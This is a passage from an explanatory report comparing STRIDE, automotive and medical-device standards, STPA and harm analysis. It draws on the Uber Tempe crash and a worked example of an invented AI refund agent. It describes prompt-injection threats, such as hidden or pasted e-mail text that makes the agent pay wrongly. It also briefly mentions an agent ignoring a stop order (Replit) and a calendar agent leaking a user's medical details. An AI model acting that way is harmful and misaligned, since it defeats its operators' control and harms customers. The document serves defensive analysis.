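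The likely reason is that these methods start from attacks. Looking for ways someone could poison, trick or overload a model does not turn up a market report that is wrong even though nobody interfered with it. ASTRIDE's A would probably miss this kind of error too. PHANTOM-B has a prompt for hallucination, which would at least lead its users to consider such errors, but nobody has tried PHANTOM-B on this system.

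Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven points, including usefulness and effort required. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every point. All three methods got their lowest scores for finding threats involving human behavior, which fits the empty rows. Participants valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks most, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". When asked what would make them adopt such a method, they mentioned checklists, short training sessions, a connection to their ticketing system, and clear ownership.

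The study is small. It covers one system at one company, and the seven participants read a report on the methods but did not use them. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP risk and left a cell blank when the match was unclear, so more generous matching might fill in a few. The OWASP list is also about security and has no entry for bias or distribution shift, so the study could not have shown whether the methods find those.

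Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend that future methods show where a flawed output could travel in a system, who is responsible for checking it, and when relying on it becomes dangerous. This goes further than PHANTOM-B's over-reliance prompt. On the company's diagram, a team would follow the arrow from the report-writing process to the customer and ask whether anyone reads a report before it goes out.

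### What a seventh letter for harm would need

ASTRIDE's A stays within security, since attacks on agents violate the same six properties as other attacks. A letter for "harm" or "safety" would be a bigger change, because it would cover failures in which all six properties hold. To work like the other letters, it would need a property that the threat violates, parts of the diagram it applies to, and an owner who knows how to deal with what the team finds.

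Choosing the property is the hardest part. "Correctness" would suit Fabrikam's forecast and "fairness" would suit the hiring screen, but neither fits both cases. "Safety" could cover both, but it is too broad to suggest what to look for, as are the "Safety of the system" entries in Microsoft's 2019 catalogue.

Authorization also has no definite meaning until a company decides who may do what, and Fabrikam could define correctness in the same way, for instance by requiring that a forecast fall within 10% of actual sales. But unlike a permission, which software can check when someone makes a request, a forecast can't be checked against actual sales until those sales have happened. The company would need a different kind of defence, such as testing the model on a new country's early sales before using it to decide how many people to hire.

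Fairness is even harder, because a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. A hiring screen can fail the four-fifths rule and still select equal shares of qualified men and women, so a team that puts "fairness" on its checklist still has to choose a measure.

Deciding where the letter applies would be easier. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues reproduce the STRIDE-per-element grid from Shostack's 2014 book. For the processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties on the German company's diagram, that grid gives 10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 166 questions. If the new letter applied only to the four processes that use generative AI, it would add four questions. These would take little time to ask, though some could take months to answer. A letter applied only to the model would still miss distribution shift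 and harm to anyone who is not on the diagram.

Deciding who owns a finding is more a practical problem than a logical one. A security engineer can fix a database that accepts changes from anyone, but if a team finds that a screen may disadvantage women, the company needs someone who can test pass rates, someone who knows employment law, and someone with the authority to stop using the screen. A security engineer who had to close the ticket alone might calculate the four-fifths ratio, see 0.80, and record that the screen is fair. That could be worse than leaving the question open, because the next reader would think someone qualified had answered it.

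The argument for adding a letter to STRIDE is that the developers are already meeting. They have drawn the diagram and know what the model does, and they may never hold a second meeting about harm, especially at a small company without a separate group for responsible AI. A later step can easily leave out accidents, as Microsoft's 2019 guide and bug bar left out those in the catalogue. A single checklist also suits failures such as the Replit deletion, where the same limit on access protects against both a confused agent and a malicious one.

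One argument against adding an H for "harm" is that the word is too general to prompt specific ideas. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" already covers every possible harm, and a letter that stood for everything else would only repeat it. People might also write "H: none" after a minute's thought, as they would for spoofing of a process that obviously has no login.

Adding a seventh category would not guarantee that analysts catch every threat, since they already miss some in the existing six. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied the use of STRIDE in 2015 and concluded that it takes a relatively long time and that analysts tend to overlook threats, according to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. The overlooked threats were ones that STRIDE already covers. A team that is short of time and already missing some tampering and spoofing threats would have to spend part of the same meeting on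 fairness and accuracy, which most of its members know less about.

On balance, a seventh letter makes more sense as a referral than as a category. PHANTOM-B's "missing security engineering" is already a referral in the other direction. It is too vague to identify a specific flaw, but it directs the team to a method that can. A "harm" entry on a STRIDE card could prompt the team to consider who might get hurt even if every security property held. The team would then write down a date and the name of someone outside the meeting who will look into it, and people with the right training would judge fairness or clinical accuracy in a separate analysis.

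## Separate safety and security analyses in cars and medical devices

Carmakers and medical device companies already analyze safety and security separately. Car engineers choose which analysis to use based on the cause of the harm. Medical device companies do both analyses, then pass results between them.

### Three standards for cars, and a specification for AI

A car that brakes automatically for obstacles could brake hard on an empty motorway because of a short circuit or because a hacker sent the braking command. It could also mistake a shadow for a person, even if every part works and nobody has interfered. The international standard ISO 26262 covers the short circuit, ISO/SAE 21434 covers the hacker, and ISO 21448 covers the mistaken identification.

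ISO 26262, first published in 2011, concerns malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list the dangerous situations that a malfunction could cause and give each one three ratings. Severity (S) runs from 1 to 3. Exposure (E), from 1 to 4, is how often the car is in the kind of situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability (C), from 1 to 3, is higher when the people involved are less able to avoid the harm. The standard combines the ratings in a table that works like a sum:

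S + E + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

Level D requires the strictest development and testing. A hazard that scores below 7 needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed is at level D if it scores 3 + 4 + 3.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, deals with attacks. Engineers identify threats and rate how much damage each could do and how feasible it is. The standard mentions STRIDE as one possible method for identifying them.

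ISO 21448 (2022), "Safety of the intended functionality", applies when nothing breaks and nobody attacks, but the function is still inadequate. The specification may omit a situation, or the equipment may have limits, as when low sun blinds a camera. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are dangerous and whether they are already known, and try to reduce both known and unknown dangers.

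The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Engineers first decide which parts of a system can still follow ISO 26262 and which need the newer guidance. They can check the ordinary code around a model against its specification, but a model that learned to recognize pedestrians from examples has no code that defines a pedestrian. They therefore need evidence about the model's training data and errors, including errors caused by distribution shift.

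### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

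| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
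| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 350 feet away when its radar first detected the woman crossing the road. The software tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions but discarded those positions whenever the label changed, so each time it relabelled her, it predicted her path without them. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, so it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

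The system also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed only if it had kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up very abruptly. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact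 and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little because the software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s², but the emergency began 1.2 seconds before the crash, so the software needed to predict her path earlier.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing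 group, also found in a track test that the standard car either avoided a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

### Who was watching the road

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time.

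The NTSB also found that Uber had made such inattention more likely. In the autumn of 2017, after installing a tablet that simplified note-taking, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors rarely checked the camera footage of the operators, although Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

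Research that NTSB cites shows that people are poor at watching an automatic system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. If people predictably stop watching, an operator is a weak last defence even with clear instructions. NTSB listed Uber's lack of protection against this inattention as a contributing cause, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

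### Which standard covers which cause

Only one of the four documents, ISO 26262, existed in March 2018, so Uber could not have followed the other three. The table applies all four in hindsight.

| Document | A question for engineers at Uber | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could a failed part, or two conflicting commands, stop the car from braking? | No part failed, but Uber had avoided the conflict by doing without Volvo's braking |
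| ISO/SAE 21434 | Could someone fake an obstacle or block a braking command? | No attacker was among the causes |
| ISO 21448 | What could the car meet that it can't handle, and will the operator be watching? | A person crossed away from a crosswalk while the operator looked at her phone |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How reliably does the software recognize a person pushing a bicycle at night? | The label changed repeatedly and was never "pedestrian" |

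Uber's engineers could have answered the ISO 21448 question before the crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing in the middle of the road. Uber had trained them for this on a closed course with motorized dummies but had not prepared its software for such crossings.

STRIDE would have helped little here. Under spoofing, a team could have asked whether someone might feed the radar a false obstacle, but this obstacle was real and the sensors reported no fault. Herzberg broke a traffic law and the operator broke Uber's phone policy, but neither gained access to anything. Someone might classify the lack of automatic braking from the Volvo's own system as a loss of availability, but Uber had turned that system off on purpose.

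After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing at any point on the road. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation shows that the changes address this crash, but Uber knew what the test would contain. Engineers following ISO 21448 also have to look for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

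Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a similar problem in 2025. Its cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. In December it recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations that school year, including five in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Nobody had attacked the cars and no part had broken. A stopped school bus is a known danger, but listing it as a hazard was not enough. Waymo also had to find out which versions of the situation its cars still got wrong, such as a bus seen from an unusual angle.

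### Two assessments for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. Its current security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), took effect in February and recommends that manufacturers carry out a security risk assessment alongside a separate safety risk assessment. The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 US law has required companies to submit security information for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

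Safety assessments for medical devices usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. One reason FDA gives for not simply adding attacks to that assessment is that safety and security assessments cover partly different harms. ISO 14971 covers injury, damage to property or the environment, and delayed or missed care when a device is unavailable. A security assessment can also include harm to a company's business or reputation, which FDA does not consider when it judges whether a device is safe and effective.

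The other reason is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack from past data. A manufacturer can count how often a pump's motor has failed in a million hours of use and expect a similar rate next year. No such count exists for a flaw that no attacker has found yet, and the rate of attacks could jump once someone publishes instructions for exploiting it. FDA therefore has manufacturers assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It expects exploitation to become easier as a device ages, so if a hired tester can break in, the manufacturer should assume that attackers will later find it easier.

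The safety and security assessments of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, depend on each other. If a tester finds that anyone on the hospital's network can change the dose, the security team judges how hard this is to exploit. FDA advises the team to assume that an adversary already controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. But the security team may not know what ten times the intended dose would do to a patient, so the safety team has to assess that. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

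The teams also have to share their defences with each other, because FDA warns that a control for one kind of risk can create the other kind. Locking the pump after five wrong passwords stops an attacker from guessing, but may also lock out a nurse during an emergency. An override that lets any nurse change the dose without logging in solves that problem, but gives an attacker a way around the password. Each team would miss this conflict if it checked only its own list.

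The two ratings can also be very different. FDA points out that a device with a high software risk may have a low security risk because of its design, and vice versa. FDA's example for how security needs scale is a thermometer, which needs few security controls when it has no connections but far more once another device uses its readings to control something critical.

FDA says that security failures can happen "either intentionally or unintentionally", which is close to the broad reading of STRIDE in Kohnfelder and Garg's memo. A pump that accidentally sends one patient's records to another hospital would therefore belong in the security assessment.

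Medical devices do not need a separate counterpart to ISO 21448, because ISO 14971 already covers hazards in normal use as well as those from faults. A sepsis alarm that misses cancer patients while working as designed would fall under the safety assessment. But the manufacturer still has to think of such patients, and a general instruction to consider normal use does little to prompt that.

### Putting STRIDE into a hazard analysis

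Researchers have proposed many ways to combine safety and security analyses. Some keep the two separate and reconcile them afterwards, while others produce a single analysis. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines STRIDE with the HARA that carmakers use. Engineers look for STRIDE threats and rate each one by the resources and knowledge an attacker would need and by how serious the result would be. The rating helps them decide how many countermeasures to consider. They then add the threats that could affect the car's safety to the hazard analysis.

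For the car with automatic braking, a forged radar message is tampering. It could make the car stop suddenly on a motorway, so analysts would include it in the HARA and rate its severity, exposure and controllability. Copying the car's location history would violate confidentiality but hurt nobody physically, so that threat would stay in the security analysis. The method adds causes to the HARA that carmakers might otherwise leave out. Macher and colleagues argue that, as cars become more connected, it is unacceptable to assume that safety systems are immune to attack.

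The exposure rating fits attacks badly, however. Suppose a steering fault is dangerous only on an icy mountain bend, and engineers rate it 3 for severity, 1 for exposure and 3 for controllability. The sum is 7, which is level A. An attacker who can trigger the fault at will can wait for the ice, so the rarity of icy bends gives no protection. If the engineers raised exposure to 4 to account for this, the sum would be 10, and the fault would move from the least strict level to the strictest. FDA avoids this problem by assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

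Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) extends an older method in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects. FMVEA adds the ways an attacker could make the part misbehave, which engineers can take from STRIDE. The entry for a car's radar sensor would include both "sends no signal" and "sends a signal that an attacker forged". Either could make the car miss an obstacle, and comparing the radar with a camera would help against both, whereas separate safety and security teams might have designed two defences.

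Like the older method, FMVEA is limited because it examines one part and one cause at a time. An attack with several steps, like the one on Hugging Face, can be hard to recognize from separate entries. The Tempe crash can be hard to recognize for the same reason, since it resulted from a label that kept changing, a rule that discarded earlier positions, a braking delay, a disabled safety system and a distracted operator. A method such as STPA, which examines how the parts of a system control one another, suits these cases better.

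SAHARA and FMVEA also cover only malfunctions and attacks, two of the three causes of hazards that the car standards distinguish. Uber's software did not malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262, because it did what its designers had specified. A team using either method could list "fails to brake for a pedestrian" as a hazard, look for a broken part or an attacker, and find neither. It would also need to check, as ISO 21448 requires, whether the system could be unsafe while working as specified.

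Researchers have mostly used example systems to demonstrate methods that merge safety and security analysis. A demonstration can show that a merged method finds threats that a hazard analysis alone missed, but a separate security team using STRIDE might have found them too. Showing that merging is better would require giving the same system to a team using a merged method and to separate safety and security teams, then comparing what they found and how long they took.

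### What separation costs

Separate safety and security analyses create extra work, though hardly anyone seems to have measured how much. Both teams have to describe the same system and keep their descriptions up to date. FDA asks for a safety assessment and a security assessment of each known vulnerability in a device's software components, so a device with 40 known vulnerabilities needs 80 assessments. Many of the safety assessments may be short because the vulnerability cannot affect a patient, but someone still has to establish that.

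Merging the two analyses into one document would save some of this work but add other work, because each change to a security rating would reopen the safety analysis. Security ratings can change overnight, whereas the safety rating for an overdose rarely changes because the drug's effect on the body stays the same.

The more serious problem is a danger that neither analysis covers. The Tempe car had two braking systems, each reasonably designed for its own purpose. Uber switched one off to avoid radar interference and conflicting commands, but did not replace all of its functions. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, and engineers from the two companies agreed on which braking command should take priority, so both systems could run together. Before the crash, however, Uber had no safety division and no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public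 roads. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did that job as well.

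## Running STRIDE beside a hazard and harm analysis: a worked example

A software team can keep STRIDE unchanged and run a safety analysis and a harm analysis alongside it, much as medical device companies pair safety analysis with security analysis. The following example uses an invented system to show which problems each of the three covers.

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances uses an agent to handle refund e-mails. The agent reads each e-mail, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. The shop promises a refund within 14 days to anyone who returns an item in the first month. The agent may refund up to €200, and customers with larger claims have to phone. The money normally goes back to the card used for the purchase, but if that card has expired, the agent can send it to a bank account that the customer names.

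### The diagram and six threats

The data flow diagram has three outside parties: the customer, a supervisor at the shop, and the payment company. It has two processes, the agent and the refund service, which is an ordinary program that sends payment instructions. The two data stores are the order table and the refund log. Nine arrows connect them:

- Customer to agent: e-mails
- Agent to customer: replies
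- Supervisor to agent: refund rules and orders to stop
- Order table to agent: what the customer bought and whether the parcel has come back
- Agent to refund service: refund requests
- Refund service to payment company: payment instructions
- Payment company to refund service: confirmations and rejections
- Refund service to refund log: payments made
- Refund log to supervisor: a weekly list of payments

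One trust boundary separates the shop's systems from the customer and the payment company. A second separates the agent from the refund service, because anyone who can send an e-mail can influence the agent. Checking each element as Hernan and colleagues did for Fabrikam gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 51 questions. The table lists one threat for each letter of STRIDE.

| Letter | Threat to the refund system |
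|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger forges a customer's address and asks for the refund to go to his own bank account |
| Tampering | An employee raises the price of his own past order in the order table, then returns the item |
| Repudiation | A customer denies receiving a refund, and the log does not show which account the money went to |
| Information disclosure | The agent's reply gives one customer's address to someone else |
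| Denial of service | Someone sends 50,000 e-mails, and genuine claims wait for weeks |
| Elevation of privilege | Hidden text in an e-mail makes the agent issue a refund above €200 |

The defences are mostly familiar. The refund service can reject any request above €200, whatever the agent asks for.

### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety analysis that starts from losses and hazards and works back to their causes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from her theory that accidents often come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Although no part of any car had failed, the ferries' movement disabled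 the cars, and nobody could drive them off until enough tow trucks arrived.

The analysis has four steps. In the first, the team asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value and defines a loss for each answer. Customers value their money and their privacy, and the shop values its money. The team then lists hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.

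| Hazard | Loss |
|---|---|
| The shop has paid out money that it does not owe | The shop loses money |
| A valid claim is still unpaid after 14 days | A customer goes without money |
| A refund has gone to an account that is not the customer's | The customer or the shop loses money |
| Someone else has a customer's order details | The customer loses privacy |

"The agent hallucinates" and "someone tricks the agent" are not on the list because they are causes of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes a team overlook other causes later. They also suggest listing at most about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" because it doesn't specify the danger.

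Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shop must pay every valid claim within 14 days". A team can also write constraints that apply after a hazard occurs. If the shop pays the wrong person, for instance, it must find out while it can still recover the money.

### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller sends control actions to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. It chooses those actions partly based on its beliefs about the current situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. In this system, the supervisor controls the agent by setting rules and ordering it to stop. The agent controls the refund service through the action "issue refund", and the refund service instructs the payment company.

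This drawing has the same parts as the data flow diagram, but the team uses it to ask what information each controller needs and whether that information reaches it. The team finds two gaps almost at once. The agent reads the order table but not the refund log, so it cannot check whether it has already paid a claim. The supervisor sees a weekly list of payments but no list of refusals, so she cannot notice when the agent turns down valid claims. Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the structure can make such flaws obvious.

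They also stress that an arrow for a control action does not mean that anyone obeys it. The supervisor's order to stop is only as effective as the means of enforcing it, as Lemkin discovered with Replit's agent.

### Four ways to issue a refund unsafely

In the third step, the team asks when each control action would cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the "issue refund" action.

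| Kind | When the agent's action is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action | It issues no refund when a customer has returned a faulty kettle on time | A valid claim goes unpaid |
| Providing the action | It issues a refund when it has already refunded that order, or when the named account belongs to someone else | The shop pays money it does not owe, or pays the wrong person |
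| Wrong time or order | It issues a refund before the warehouse has opened the parcel, or after 14 days | The shop pays for an empty box, or the customer waits too long |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single payment | None |

The last kind applies only to actions with a duration. If the shop repaid expensive items in three monthly instalments, the agent could stop after two, and the team would have to fill in that row.

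The context matters more than the action. Issuing refunds is the agent's job, so the team can't tell whether "the agent issues a refund" is dangerous without a context such as "when it has already refunded that order". For actions with an amount, the team also checks whether the amount could be too large or too small, such as a €20 refund for a €200 mixer.

The same analysis applies to people in the system. The supervisor acts unsafely if she does not order the agent to stop while it is paying hundreds of false claims, or if she orders it to stop during a sale and leaves the order in place for three weeks.

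Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them. The team can still miss a context, such as a customer sending back an empty box.

### Why the agent would pay twice

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain each unsafe action. A controller may break down, follow a flawed procedure, receive an unsafe command from a higher-level controller, or hold a false belief about the situation. False beliefs often come from missing feedback, as in this case.

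A customer returns a kettle, and on Monday the agent refunds her €60. Her bank takes five days to show the payment, so on Thursday she writes to ask where her money is. The agent reads the order table, which shows the return but not the refund, and issues another €60. The customer is honest, the agent follows its rules, and every security property holds. To prevent this, the shop can let the agent read the refund log and make the refund service reject a second payment for the same return.

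A team also has to consider correct actions that have no effect. Suppose the agent issues a refund on time, but the payment company rejects it because the account number is missing a digit. The refund service receives the rejection but does not report it to anyone. The agent tells the customer that her money is on its way, so she waits for it.

To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could cause each scenario by forging, altering, blocking or intercepting information. A customer could paste a paragraph into his e-mail that looks like a note from the warehouse confirming that his parcel has arrived. If the agent treats it as genuine, the shop pays for a mixer that the customer still has. STPA can therefore find attacks, but only those that lead to a hazard on the team's list.

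Teams tend to get stuck on this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help newcomers who stall and partly to help reviewers find gaps. According to the handbook, the most common mistake is to list single factors such as "bank is slow". The double refund happens only when a slow bank, an order table without refunds and a worried customer combine.

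### Customers who write in a second language

The hazard list does not cover which claimants go unpaid. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 valid claims, 100 of them from people writing in a second language. It wrongly refuses 36 of the 900 claims from fluent writers, or 4%, and 14 of the 100 from second-language writers, or 14%. In total it wrongly refuses 50, or 5%. A team that had decided to tolerate 5% would be satisfied, even though second-language writers are more than three times as likely to be wrongly refused.

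The cause can be an ordinary language mistake. A German speaker whose replacement kettle never arrived may write "I did not become the kettle", because the German *bekommen* means "to receive". A person would probably understand this, but the agent may reply that it cannot find a complaint in the message.

A harm analysis starts from the people affected and asks how the system could hurt them, including when it works as designed. Microsoft's version, harms modeling, begins with a list of stakeholders that includes bystanders and groups that people often overlook or stigmatize. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* then supplies four sentence patterns, for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. For the shop, a team might complete them like this:

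- Intended use: if the shop uses the agent to judge claims, customers writing in a second language could lose refunds that they are owed.
- Unintended use: if a customer uses the refund address to report that a kettle caught fire, other buyers could suffer burns because the agent refunds him and tells nobody.
- System error: if the refund service fails, a customer with little money could miss a rent payment while she waits.
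- Misuse: a violent former partner could ask the agent about an order to find out where a customer now lives.

Microsoft's *Types of harm* adds a long list of harm categories, with questions to ask about each. One is "loss of effective remedy", which covers people who cannot get an explanation of a decision or challenge it. The shop's phone line takes only claims above €200, so a customer whose €60 claim the agent refuses has nobody to complain to. The team then rates each harm's severity, scale and probability, and how often a person would experience it.

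These ratings and the list itself are judgements. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* calls harms modeling the ethical equivalent of threat modeling, but says that a team's imagination depends on its members' own experience. A team of native speakers could fill in all four sentences and never think of the German customer. The team would do better to start by asking people who have written to the shop in a second language, or by counting refusals by language. It would also have to choose a measure of fairness, as with the hiring screen.

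ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, is a more formal alternative. One clause covers the places and languages in which an organization will use a system, which leads more directly to this customer than a general question about stakeholders. Other clauses cover who is responsible for the assessment, who approves it, and when to review it. The standard gives guidance rather than requirements, and an annex explains how to align the assessment with the organization's other assessments.

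A team could also have found the German customer's problem with STPA. Leveson and Thomas count anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss, so "customers receive unequal service" would qualify. But someone has to propose that loss at the start, and engineers who think of hazards as things that go wrong for everybody may not do so.

### What each method found

The table collects the findings so far. The STPA column covers only the "issue refund" action.

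| Finding | STRIDE | STPA | Harm analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged sender gets someone's refund | Found | Found | |
| Hidden or pasted text makes the agent pay wrongly | Found | Found | |
| A flood of e-mails delays genuine claims | Found | Found | |
| A reply reveals a customer's address | Found | | Found |
| An employee changes a price in the order table | Found | | |
| The shop cannot prove where a refund went | Found | | |
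| The agent pays twice when a customer asks again | | Found | |
| The payment company rejects a refund and nobody hears of it | | Found | |
| The supervisor never sees refusals | | Found | |
| The agent refuses more valid claims in a second language | | | Found |
| Nobody hears a complaint about a refused claim | | | Found |
| The agent refunds a man whose kettle caught fire and warns nobody | | | Found |

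Four of the twelve findings appear twice. An invented example can show only what the methods tend to find, and a longer session would change which findings they share. For instance, an STPA of the agent's replies would have found the address, and an STPA of changes to the order table would have found the price.

The overlap is useful because the methods lead to different fixes. A security engineer who worries about 50,000 hostile e-mails would limit how many each sender can submit. Someone who starts from claims that stay unpaid for more than 14 days might have the agent answer the oldest first and have the shop call in staff when the queue grows. The second set of fixes also works when 5,000 honest customers write in the same week about a faulty batch of kettles.

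The shop also has to decide whether this is worth the time. STRIDE gives 51 questions. The refund system has about five control actions, so the third step of STPA has about 5 × 4 = 20 boxes to fill, but one box can hold several unsafe actions, each needing several scenarios. A small shop might reasonably settle for STRIDE and the lighter PHANTOM-B, and do a full STPA only for "issue refund".

### What studies of machine learning systems have found

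Early research mostly asked whether safety methods from aviation and engineering would suit machine learning. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced participants to STPA and to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the older method on which FMVEA builds, and asked for their first impressions.

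In FMEA a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three is its priority. If the shop scored the unequal refusals 6 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 9 for detection, the priority would be 216. A reply with a misspelled name might get 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection score as rising when a failure is more likely to be detected, but that would give easily noticed failures a higher priority.)

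The interviewees thought that both methods could bring useful structure to work that was often disjointed, but they expected difficulty fitting them into the fast pace of the industry. Their opinions don't show that the methods find more problems, since the participants were reacting to a description. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a later case study, applied FMEA and STPA to the development of a text-to-image model to look for social and ethical risks.

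Work on language models since 2025 has been more concrete. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has the example closest to the refund agent, a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it conflicts with a meeting. Nobody has attacked the agent, but it e-mails her colleagues to move the meeting and tells them why.

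Doshi and colleagues adapted the first steps of STPA to find such problems in advance. They listed stakeholders and what each valued, turned those values into losses, and looked for behaviour that would cause them. This led to two requirements. E-mails about a change must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees when a meeting moves. They translated the requirements into rules that software outside the agent enforces. The software can block an action, require one, allow one without asking, or get the user's confirmation first. For the refund agent, the same scheme could block a second payment for the same return and require an entry in the order table after the first payment.

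They then modeled the system in Alloy, a tool that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. After they added the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is strong but applies only to a model of the agent, because Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software. The rules also depend on labels that mark data as private, and a wrong label would let the appointment through. They don't report how long the analysis took.

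Other researchers have used STPA to study loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites a 2025 application of STPA by Mylius that found causes less structured methods can miss. It acknowledges that it did not compare its own framework with one built on another method. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through the STPA steps for one loss-of-control hazard and derives constraints from it.

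*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes AI-FMEA, an adaptation of FMEA that records the causes, warning signs and controls for each way an AI system can fail. The causes include bad data, shortcut learning, changes to outside tools, staff who trust the system too much, and adversaries. A team could record distribution shift and prompt injection in the same table, as Microsoft's 2019 catalogue tried to do, but with a warning sign and a control beside each.

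Researchers disagree about the cost of STPA. Leveson and Thomas, who created or helped develop the method, claim that it has found every cause that older methods found, and many more, for much less time and money. They are comparing it with other demanding methods from aviation and similar industries. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and says that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake. Both descriptions can be true, because a software team that does no hazard analysis will find any such analysis a lot of work.

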